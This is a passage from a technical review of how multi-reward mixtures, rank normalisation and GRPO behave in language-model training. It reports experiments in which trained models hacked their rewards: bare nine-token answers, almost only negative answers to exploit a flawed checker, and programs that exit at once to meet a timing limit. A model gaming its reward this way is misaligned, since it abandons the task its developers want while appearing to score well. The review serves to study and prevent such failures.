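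Standardising each score within the group doesn't avoid this problem either. Suppose x scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, while y scores 0 and 1. Adding a response z with scores of −1 and 0.5 makes the safety scores twice as spread out as the helpfulness scores. Dividing by these spreads halves the relative weight of safety, and y overtakes x. The order of x and y is independent of z only if the scales don't depend on the group, for example when the developer divides each signal by a fixed standard deviation.

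Near-duplicates make the effect stronger. In a group of eight that contains x, y and six versions of z, the weighted rank of x is 0.2 and that of y is 0.83. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that language models often produce many versions of the same answer that differ only in wording or length. The Borda count is sensitive to the number of versions, even though that number is weak evidence of what people prefer.

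### Reward models already contain a Borda count

A reward model trained on people's comparisons already combines many people's preferences into one order. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, this is also a Borda count. They define a response's Borda score as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative $v$:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_v\left[P(y \text{ beats } v)\right]$$

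The ideal conditions are unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response any score. When Bradley-Terry training reaches its lowest loss, each response's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_y - r_v)}}\right] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r_y$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The mathematics is much older than language models. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied it to human feedback that mixes people with different aims without recording who wanted what, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version of the same proof.

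The reversal can therefore happen inside a single reward model. Suppose 60% of annotators care most about safety and rank the responses x, y, z, while 40% care most about helpfulness and rank them y, z, x. The Borda scores are 0.6 for x, 0.7 for y and 0.2 for z, half the weighted points in the table. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these preferences gives y a score about 0.3 higher than x, so it predicts that 42% of people prefer x to y, when in fact 60% do. If the annotators had compared only x and y, the reward model would have put x first.

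Halpern and colleagues add that many developers replace divided votes with the majority's choice before training. With this change, the rule counts how many other responses each response beats by majority. In the example, x beats both y and z by 60% to 40%, so x comes first. The same votes can thus produce a reward model that favours x or y, depending on how developers process them.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists some consequences of Borda-like training. Averaging can dilute a large group's strong preference or smooth away a rare but important one, and annotators who understand the rule can adjust their labels to influence the result.

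Real reward models don't meet the ideal conditions, because the same parameters determine the scores of all responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can make a reward model rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The weights in a mixture of ranks can't correct this, because a weight of 0.4 on a helpfulness model applies to whatever compromise between annotators its training produced.

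### Expected rank is a win rate against the current policy

The other responses in a GRPO group come from the policy itself, so a response's average rank measures how it compares with what the policy currently writes. Let $p$ be the chance that a response outscores a fresh sample from the current policy under one signal, with a tie counted as half a win. Its rescaled rank, which is the share of the others it beats minus the share that beat it, then averages

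$$\mathbb{E}[u] = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

A response that beats 80% of what the policy writes has an expected rescaled rank of 0.6 in a group of any size. Larger groups only make the rank less noisy. Without ties, its standard deviation is 0.30 in groups of eight and 0.10 in groups of 64.

For the mixture, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_k w_k\,(2p_k - 1)$$

where $p_k$ is the win rate under signal $k$. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, two percentage points of win rate on safety are worth three on helpfulness. GRPO's final division makes this approximate, because the divisor varies from group to group.

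Vojnovic and Yun derived the same formula for ordinary GRPO with one reward and groups of two. The objective in that case is twice the chance that a response beats one from the previous policy, minus one. Ranking gives the same kind of objective in larger groups.

This reward averages zero in every group, so a developer needs a separate measure to track progress. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that with rewards of this kind, where one response's gain is another's loss, GRPO's update is generally not the gradient of any objective, so there is no fixed quantity that training increases. The paper also shows that if a developer adds such a win rate to an ordinary reward, GRPO gives the win rate $G/(G-1)$ times its stated weight in groups of $G$ responses, which is double in groups of two and 14% extra in groups of eight.

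### The trade-off changes as the policy improves

Since the comparison is with the current policy, the same weights can favour different responses at different stages of training. Suppose the policy can write only x, y and z, ranked as before. The table gives each response's expected reward early in training, when half the policy's responses are z and the rest are split evenly between x and y, and later, when z has fallen to 10%:

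| Response | Expected reward, 50% z | Expected reward, 10% z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | +0.15 | +0.11 |
| y | +0.45 | +0.01 |
| z | −0.30 | −0.54 |

At first, training favours y over x by a wide margin. As z becomes rarer, the margin shrinks, and x overtakes y once z makes up less than 20% of the responses.

If training continued until z had disappeared, only x and y would be left. Response x ranks higher on safety, which has the larger weight, so its probability would keep rising until the policy wrote nothing else. Because the two signals rank x and y in opposite orders, the weights would affect only the size of the gap between the totals, which GRPO's standardisation cancels. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would therefore give the same advantages as 0.9 and 0.1. In this simplified setting, each group's Borda count can favour y while repeated training still ends at x, which beats every other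 response under a weighted majority.

Halpern and colleagues describe a related result for Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against its own responses. If one response beats every other by majority, the ideal policy without a KL penalty always outputs that response.

A real policy probably won't reach this extreme, because it can't adjust each response's probability separately, training stops early, and a KL penalty helps some of the older responses keep some probability. But weights of 0.6 and 0.4 don't guarantee a lasting 60–40 compromise.

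With three signals, there may be no stable result. Suppose the signals have equal weights and rank three responses, from best to worst, as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two signals to one. If the policy mostly produces x, z earns the highest reward. Once z is common, y earns the most, and once y is common, x does.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues compared every response with a fixed set of reference responses, which stops the target from moving. But the comparison becomes less informative as the policy improves, because a policy that already beats nearly all the references can gain little more.

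### Signals that agree vote as a bloc

Weights also have a different effect when signals are correlated. Scale each signal's ranks to have a variance of 1, and let $S$ be their weighted sum. The covariance of signal $k$ with the mixture is then

$$\text{Cov}(\text{signal } k, S) = w_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\, \rho_{jk}$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the rank correlation between signals $j$ and $k$. The formula holds because a signal with unit variance has a covariance of 1 with itself and of $\rho_{jk}$ with each of the others. Every signal gets its own weight plus a share of the weight of the signals that agree with it. Dividing by the standard deviation of $S$ turns the covariance into a correlation.

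Suppose a developer combines three helpfulness models and one safety classifier, each with a weight of 0.25. The helpfulness models have rank correlations of 0.9 with each other and 0 with the classifier. Each helpfulness model then has a covariance of 0.25 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.70 with the mixture, while the classifier has only its own 0.25. The variance of the mixture is the weighted sum of these covariances, 0.5875, so its standard deviation is 0.77:

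| Weight of each helpfulness model | Weight of the classifier | Correlation with the mixture, helpfulness | Correlation with the mixture, safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The second row shows an easy improvement. The developer first divides the weight equally between the two qualities, then splits the half for helpfulness among the three models.

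Correlated signals are common. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts at consulting tasks on five criteria meant to be distinct. The correlations between them ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.60, which suggests that the criteria measure only two or three underlying qualities. If rank correlations were similar and a developer added a sixth, unrelated criterion with equal weight, the new criterion would correlate with the mixture at 0.24, while each of the original five would correlate with it at about 0.80.

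*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) raises the same objection to equal weights in lists of criteria. Overlapping criteria count one property more than once, and several minor criteria, such as those for style, can together outweigh factual correctness.

When two signals conflict, the mixture can correlate negatively with the one that has the smaller weight, even though that weight is positive. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a rank correlation of −0.8, the signals' covariances with the mixture are 0.28 and −0.08, so responses that do better on the second signal get slightly lower rewards on average. If the two orders are exact opposites, training proceeds as if the second signal didn't exist, as it does when only x and y are left.

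Changing the weights can't always fix this. If two signals have a correlation of 0.9, the one with less weight still correlates with the mixture at least 90% as strongly as the other does, even if its weight is zero, so no non-negative weights can make one signal four times as influential as the other.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, found this problem in published indices. They examined six, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. In many cases, a component's stated importance was very different from its measured influence, and correlations often prevented any set of non-negative weights from achieving the stated importance.

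It is also hard to say how much each signal contributes. In the first row of the table, the three helpfulness models account for 89% of the mixture's variance if each covariance between two signals is split equally between them, but the equal split is a convention. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that a component's unique contribution is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated.

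A developer with labelled data can choose weights by how well the totals rank responses. Fan and colleagues trained a small network to choose weights this way for lists of criteria. The network's weights ranked more groups correctly than equal weights did in nine of ten settings, while the official weights did so in four. Weights chosen this way may not match anyone's view of what matters most.

### The objection to adding ranks

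Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, object that converting scores to ranks doesn't by itself justify adding the ranks across judges. Addition makes sense on an interval scale, where equal steps represent equal differences, as degrees do for temperature. Ranks have equal steps only because the formula spaces them equally. A drop of one place on safety might reflect a trivial difference in wording or the difference between safe and dangerous advice, but either changes the sum by the same amount.

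One proposal is to calibrate each judge against a common target on separate data, for instance with isotonic calibration. This method finds the curve that best fits the target as a function of the judge's scores, without ever sloping downwards. For example, if five answers in order of increasing score are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, their target values are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third values are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Each value estimates the chance that an answer with that score is correct. The calibration can create ties but never reverses a judge's order, and it replaces the equal steps of ranking with steps estimated from data. Once every judge's scores are in this unit, adding them has a clear meaning.

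It is hard to find a target for calibration. A program can check answers in mathematics, but open-ended tasks need another judge. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges that might serve as the target. The judges' rank correlation was 0.42 on GSM8K's mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so calibrating against one could give very different results from calibrating against the other. Afrin and Shihab also acknowledge that calibration can fail when the policy keeps changing in response to the scores, as it does in GRPO. Ranks don't need recalibrating, because they are computed afresh within each group.

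Their argument also assumes that all the judges measure the same quality. Safety and helpfulness are different qualities, so even with perfectly calibrated scores, the developer would have to decide how much of one to trade for the other. Ranks at least let the developer state that tradeoff explicitly, as a number of places or percentage points of win rate, whereas with raw scores it is obscured by the reward models' arbitrary scales. This is a good reason to prefer ranks to uncalibrated raw scores, but it doesn't answer the objection about unequal steps.

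How much accuracy this costs seems to depend on the judge. Fan and colleagues also measured how often RLVR², which uses only the order under each criterion, put a whole group in the right order:

| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Order only (RLVR²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30% | 65.95% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 13.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89% | 84.65% |
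| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 38.76% |

Discarding the gaps lowered the weaker judge's result on PointRubric by nine percentage points but made little difference to the stronger judge's, and on RubricHub-6 it slightly improved the stronger judge's result. The comparison doesn't directly test adding ranks, because RLVR² averages Bradley-Terry scores instead. The criteria are also yes/no questions, so a large gap often means that one response meets the criterion and the other doesn't. Gaps in a reward model's scores for general quality may carry less information, in which case ranking would lose less.

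## What happens to a weighted mixture as training pushes on it?

A policy can raise a weighted total by improving on every signal, or by neglecting a hard signal and scoring well on an easy one. Two papers from 2026 report many training runs in which the policy neglected the hard signal, including runs where every signal measured exactly what it was meant to.

### Three definitions of hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true objective hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If $J(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$, this means that there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

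$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In one example, a robot's owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the proxy gives one point per clean room. The proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, by 2 points to 1, while the owner prefers the clean kitchen, by 3 to 2.5. Each point is accurate, because the robot gets it only for a clean room, so the fault is in the weights. If the clean kitchen were worth 2, the proxy would never rank two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner.

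That is true only if the robot cleans the same rooms every time. Suppose one policy always cleans just the kitchen, while another always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom half the time. The attic policy averages 1.5 points and the kitchen policy 1, but the attic policy is worth 1.75 to the owner and the kitchen policy 2. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the general theorem. If a policy can vary its probabilities freely, even within a small range, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. Language models can vary their probabilities this way, so almost any error in the weights makes a mixture hackable. But this doesn't show that training will ever reach the worse policy.

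Li and colleagues, in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, therefore look at the policy that maximises the mixture. A mixture exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy $\pi_f$ that maximises it, some other policy $\pi$ has a lower mixture reward but a higher true reward:

$$J_f(\pi_f) > J_f(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi_f) < J^*(\pi)$$

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a different threshold, under which a proxy is hackable if its best policy does worse on the true objective than the starting policy. Suppose a model starts with 7% accuracy, the mixture's best policy reaches 12%, and training on correctness alone would reach 31%. If accuracy is the true objective, this is multi-reward hacking, but not hacking by the standard of *Correlated Proxies*.

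### A hard signal and an easy one

Li and colleagues prove that treating two signals equally can be enough to cause multi-reward hacking. In their model, the policy answers a single prompt with one of three kinds of response. The primary signal, such as correctness, and the auxiliary signal, such as brevity, are both pass/fail. The chances of each outcome are:

| Kind of response | Both signals | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
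| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favours the auxiliary signal | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Favours the primary signal | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |
| Favours neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The compatibility $\eta$ (eta) is the chance of satisfying both signals. The primary success rate $\rho$ (rho) is the chance that, in the remaining cases, a response aimed at the primary signal passes it, so a low $\rho$ means the task is hard.

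With $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and one point per signal, the auxiliary-favouring response averages 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.10 points. The primary-favouring one averages 0.1 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.01. The difference of 0.09 comes from the 9% of cases in which a response aims at the primary signal and gets nothing. In general, the difference is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

where $f$ is the rule that combines the signals, so the last factor is the value of one satisfied signal.

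GRPO changes the odds of each kind of response in proportion to its probability times its average advantage, so a common response can become more likely at first even if a rare one has a higher advantage. With the same $\eta$ and $\rho$, if 80% of responses satisfy nothing, 19% favour the primary signal and 1% favour the auxiliary one, the odds initially shift towards the primary signal. But the responses that satisfy nothing gradually disappear, leaving two kinds. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so one kind then has a positive average advantage and the other a negative one. The auxiliary-favouring response has the better distribution of rewards, so its average advantage is positive and its probability rises towards 1 from any starting point.

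Li and colleagues calculated an example that starts with 45% primary-favouring and 5% auxiliary-favouring responses. With a step size of 0.1, GRPO takes about 10,000 updates to make 99% of responses auxiliary-favouring, and Dr. GRPO takes about 22,000. If the true objective gives the primary signal a weight of 0.9 and the auxiliary one 0.1, this is overoptimisation even though both signals are accurate. The true reward first rises and then falls towards 0.19, whereas the primary-favouring response would have earned 0.83.

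Whether it counts as hacking depends on what the developers want. If their true weights are $w_P$ and $w_A$, the primary-favouring response is better only if $\rho\, w_P > w_A$. Developers who value both signals equally get the policy they want.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Both signals are pass/fail, and the combination rule treats them alike. A response that satisfies one signal must score higher than one that satisfies neither.
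- The auxiliary-favouring response always passes its signal, while $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1.
- No kind of response satisfies both signals more often than $\eta$. This is a strong assumption, because a real policy might learn to write short, correct solutions. A response that satisfied both signals 60% of the time and neither otherwise would average 1.2 points, and Dr. GRPO would select it instead.
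- The policy adjusts the probability of each kind of response separately and follows the average update, without sampling noise, clipping or a KL penalty.
- Training continues indefinitely. With $\eta = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, one calculation took a million updates.

### Does the theorem apply to ranks?

Ranking a pass/fail signal only centres it and multiplies it by a constant. An equal-weight sum of two ranked pass/fail signals therefore gives the same GRPO advantages as the plain sum, and the theorem covers it exactly. The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which standardises each signal separately, because passing one signal can then raise the combined reward more than passing the other in the same group.

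None of the studies reviewed here proves or tests a similar result for ranked continuous scores, and Li and colleagues leave more general rewards to future work. A simple calculation points the same way, though. Suppose a policy writes either careful answers or short ones. Short answers always rank higher on brevity, while careful answers win a share $s$ of their comparisons with short ones on quality. Expected ranks depend only on win rates, and comparisons between answers of the same kind cancel out on average. Short answers therefore get the higher expected reward whenever

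$$w_{\text{brevity}} > w_{\text{quality}}\,(2s - 1)$$

With equal weights, this is true for any $s$ below 1. If careful answers win 90% of comparisons, quality needs more than 1.25 times the weight of brevity, and if they win 60%, it needs more than five times the weight. The condition doesn't depend on how common each kind of answer is, so starting with mostly careful answers wouldn't help. It also doesn't depend on how much better the careful answers are, because ranks discard that information. The calculation is only a guide, because it leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

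### Mathematics experiments

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 500 steps, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. The primary signal was a correct final answer. The auxiliary signal was either brevity (fewer than 200 tokens) or a deliberately flawed check that passed any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative.

The table shows the share of held-out problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts. In these runs, an equal-weight rank mixture would have matched the equal-weight sum.

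| Rule | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Sum, equal weights | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 4.0% | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| Lower of the two signals | 14.2% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Adjustable auxiliary weight | 14.0% | 3.5% | 22.2% | 4.0% |
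| Dr. GRPO, equal weights | 17.4% | 3.6% | 21.2% | 3.9% |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 2.1% |

With the brevity signal, models trained under most of these rules wrote a bare answer of about nine tokens. With the negative-answer signal, models trained on an equal-weight sum or with MO-GRPO gave a negative answer almost every time.

The failure with brevity is less clear-cut than the comparison with correctness-only training suggests. All but one of the brevity-trained models solved at least as many problems as before training. That baseline was easy to match, because the untrained models' responses averaged nearly 500 tokens and the limit was 512, so many probably ended before the answer. But for the 4B model, 20.7% of responses were both correct and short after training on the equal-weight sum, compared with 11.8% after training on correctness alone. The result is bad if accuracy matters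 much more than length, as it usually does in mathematics.

Taking the lower of the two signals gives no credit for satisfying only the auxiliary one, so the theorem doesn't cover this rule. The rule still failed in three of the four cases. In the negative-answer runs, it gives no reward on the 95% of problems with non-negative answers, and on the other 5% every correct answer is negative.

MO-GRPO's failure is the more important one, because Ichihara and colleagues designed the method to stop training from optimising one signal at the expense of the others. It corrects for unequal scales, but here the problem is that one signal is easier to satisfy. Suppose seven of eight responses are long and one is short and wrong. If all seven long responses are correct, the short one's standardised scores are +2.65 for brevity and −2.65 for correctness, which cancel out. If one long response is also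 wrong, the short one's correctness penalty shrinks to −1.73, so its advantage is +0.91, while each correct long response gets only +0.20. With the plain sum or ranks, the short response and each correct long response would all get +0.38.

MO-GRPO can therefore reinforce a rare shortcut more strongly than ranking does. In Li and colleagues' calculations with $\eta = 0.1$, MO-GRPO reached the auxiliary-favouring response after about 7,000 updates, sooner than GRPO. With $\eta = 0.2$ and the same starting point, however, it stayed with the primary-favouring response.

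### Why the policy doesn't recover

The damage was hard to undo in the run with an adjustable weight. The training program raised the weight on the auxiliary signal while fewer than half the responses satisfied that signal, and lowered the weight otherwise. Once the shortcut took over, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. Three of the four models still ended with nine-token responses or over 99% negative answers, and the fourth gave negative answers 92% of the time.

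By then, the policy rarely wrote anything else, so the groups contained few long or correct responses for GRPO to reinforce. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect with a single reward. An output gains probability in proportion to how likely it already is, so a likely output with a mediocre reward can grow at the expense of an unlikely one with a high reward. The paper proves that this can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, and shows that rewarding partly correct outputs can hurt when the policy is much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

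A KL penalty didn't solve the problem in Li and colleagues' experiments. The policy still collapsed with a weight of 0.01 and barely learned anything with a weight of 1. They didn't try any values in between.

### Programming, and other models

In programming, the primary signal was passing all the tests, and the auxiliary signal was running time. Some correct programs ran within the looser limit of 60 milliseconds, but none ran within the stricter limit of 3 milliseconds. The share of the 185 held-out problems solved in four attempts was:

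| Rule | 1.7B, 60 ms | 1.7B, 3 ms | 4B, 60 ms | 4B, 3 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 17.6% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Correctness only | 32.5% | 32.5% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Sum, equal weights | 9.6% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, equal weights | 13.2% | 0.8% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 14.8% | 1.6% | 37.2% | 12.3% |

Every mixture did worse than the untrained model. If passing the tests is the true objective, these runs therefore count as hacking even by the stricter standard of *Correlated Proxies*. With the 3-millisecond limit, the models learned to write programs that exit immediately.

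The negative-answer signal had the same effect on the 3B and 8B Llama models. The equal-weight sum reduced the share of problems solved in four attempts to about 8%, compared with 93% or more for correctness alone. Brevity did less damage in some of the Llama runs. For example, with the equal-weight sum, the 8B model learned to reason within the 128-token limit and kept at least 55% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for correctness alone.

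The collapse can also come late. For most of the run, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on correctness and negative answers was about as accurate as one trained on correctness alone. Its accuracy then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for the other model, so a developer who stopped the test early would have missed the problem.

### Lower weights delay the collapse

Li and colleagues then tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model with the negative-answer signal. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and 2–3% accuracy, compared with 31% when correctness was the only reward. On the 4B model, a weight of 0.1 prevented collapse with the negative-answer signal but not with the brevity signal, so whether a weight is safe may depend on both the model and the signal.

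Low weights fail partly because GRPO's standardisation cancels them in any group without a correct answer. The 1.7B model started at 6.8% accuracy, so more than half its groups probably contained no correct answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 4B model started at an even lower accuracy and still avoided the collapse with negative answers.

In the theoretical model, the highest safe weight depends on how hard the prompt is. The table gives the largest safe ratio of auxiliary to primary weight when no response can satisfy both signals:

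| Primary success rate $\rho$ | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, 85% primary-favouring at the start | GRPO, 10% primary-favouring at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A ratio of 1 means any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe, and a ratio of 0 means even 0.001 failed. The same limits apply to ranked pass/fail signals. Training data mixes easy and hard prompts, so no single weight is safe for all of them under GRPO. Using the same divisor for every group would keep a low weight low on hard prompts. That might make low weights more reliable, but Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights. Their remedy gives auxiliary credit only to responses that satisfy the primary signal.

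### When format and length outweigh accuracy

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in two stages. In the first, "profile aliasing", different combinations of scores can have the same total, which is the problem GDPO was designed to solve. In the second, "shortcut lock-in", the policy satisfies the easy signals first, and responses that do this then crowd out the ones it would need to learn from to improve on the hard signal.

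In one experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was trained on 10,000 mathematics problems, with equal weights for the accuracy, format and length rewards. The length reward stays at its maximum up to 2,800 tokens, then falls to zero at the 3,000-token limit. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Responses became much shorter, and most were wrong answers that met the format and length criteria.

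The format and length rewards seem to have acted as a single reward for finishing within the token limit. A response that reaches the limit loses its length reward and usually fails the format check too, because it never closes the required tags. After training with equal weights, the format and length scores were almost identical on every benchmark. Finishing in time therefore counted about twice as much as answering correctly.

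Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. For signal $i$, let $\mu_i$ be its running average, $\sigma_i$ its running standard deviation and $\Delta_i$ the latest change in $\mu_i$. With $\bar\mu$ for the mean of the $K$ running averages, the weights are

$$U_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)\left(1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}\right)\text{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{K\,U_i}{\sum_j U_j}$$

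The softplus function, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, is close to zero for very negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large positive $z$. The three factors raise the weight of a signal that lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.3 while format and length average 0.95, all three are pass/fail, and none is changing. With the settings used for mathematics, accuracy gets a weight of 2.67 and the other two get 0.17 each.

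The table shows scores averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. DRBO is an earlier method of adjusting weights.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, weights 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GRPO, DRBO favouring low-scoring signals | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| GRPO, DRBO favouring improving signals | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
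| GRPO, AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| GDPO, AMRP | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| PPO, AMRP | 57.8 | 49.3 | 59.4 |

With GRPO and equal weights, training made the model 18 percentage points less accurate. Doubling the weight of accuracy relative to each of the other signals recovered less than half of that loss. This isn't surprising if format and length move together, because their combined weight of 1.5 still equals that of accuracy, which is the case the theorem covers. Standardising each signal with GDPO helped more, but the model was still less accurate than before training.

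AMRP was the only method that raised accuracy above its starting level, and it did so with all three algorithms, but it gave up much of the gain in format and length. On the plain average of the three scores, GRPO got 75.4 with equal weights and 66.8 with AMRP, so AMRP is better only because accuracy matters more than format and length.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Yuan and colleagues report single runs, and AMRP's accuracy with GRPO varied from 54.5% to 60.7% depending on its settings. The figure in the table comes from the best settings, and the worst settings left the model slightly less accurate than before training. One benchmark, AIME, has only 30 problems, and repeating each one 32 times adds little information because the model always chose the most likely next token.

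Equal weights don't always cause a collapse. They raised the accuracy of a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters from 8.5% to 15.9%, while AMRP raised it to 18.6%. When Yuan and colleagues trained models to answer questions with citations, equal weights improved both correctness and citations on the ASQA dataset. On ELI5, they improved citations but lowered correctness, from 22.2 to 18.0 for Qwen and from 21.7 to 14.8 for a Llama model. AMRP raised the Llama model's correctness on ELI5 to 65.3. Such a large jump needs human evaluation, because the automatic correctness measure was also one of the training rewards.

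The closest they come to testing continuous scores is an experiment that adds raw helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from a learned reward model, ArmoRM, without ranking them. With equal weights, all three scores rose together, and the average increased from 57.9 to 78.9 for Qwen. AMRP reached 79.5. The three scores are strongly correlated, so there was little room for one to improve at another's expense. But they also used ArmoRM for the evaluation, so the experiment can't show whether the responses really improved.

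AMRP wouldn't work on ranks directly, because ranked scores average zero in every group, so no signal would ever lag behind. A developer would have to calculate the weights from the original scores, which need a common scale for their averages to be comparable. AMRP is also based on the assumption that a lagging signal should get more weight. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the untrained 1.7B model gave negative answers 0.7% of the time and correct ones 6.8% of the time. With the settings used for mathematics, AMRP would initially give the flawed signal about three times as much weight as correctness.

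### What ranking limits

Under rank normalisation, a signal can raise or lower a response's total by at most its weight. Suppose three reward models have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A response that exploits an error in the third model might get a raw score of a million from it. With raw scores, that would outweigh everything else, but with ranks the response gains only 0.2, the same as if it had come first by a tiny margin. If the exploit also drops the response from the middle to last place under the first model, it loses 0.5, which is more than it gained.

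This protects against extreme scores but not against shortcuts that don't need them. Pass/fail signals already have a fixed maximum, and that didn't prevent any of the collapses above. The limit also applies to the total, not to the advantage, so a signal with a small weight still determines all the advantages in a group when the other signals are tied.

Ranking can also remove a useful limit. Yuan and colleagues' length signal treats all answers under 2,800 tokens as equally good, so length has no effect in a group where every answer is shorter than that. If a developer ranked the token counts instead, an answer of 300 tokens would beat one of 310, and training would keep favouring shorter answers after they were short enough. Ranking safety scores would likewise keep rewarding tiny gains after every answer was safe enough, because ranking magnifies near-ties.

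Ranking responses by token count could make a collapse in length harder to reverse. When Li and colleagues trained the 30B model on correctness and brevity, its typical response shrank from 586 tokens to 9 early in training, but responses later regained some length and the model finished at 57.9% accuracy. Their brevity signal was pass/fail, so once every response in a group was short enough, only correctness could affect which ones scored higher. With ranked token counts, the shortest response would still have had an advantage on brevity, which would have worked against the recovery.

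## Do several reward models resist exploitation better than one?

Several reward models usually resist exploitation better than one, but they offer no protection against a flaw they all share.

### The first experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a design by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement. The 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better of two responses to each of about 46,000 prompts. Coste and colleagues trained much smaller reward models on these choices and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them. Because the gold model can score any response, they could check throughout optimisation whether the policy was really improving.

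Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. With $R_j$ for the score from model $j$ and $J$ for the number of models, there were three ways to combine the scores:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j R_j, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_j R_j, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{J}\sum_j (R_j - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

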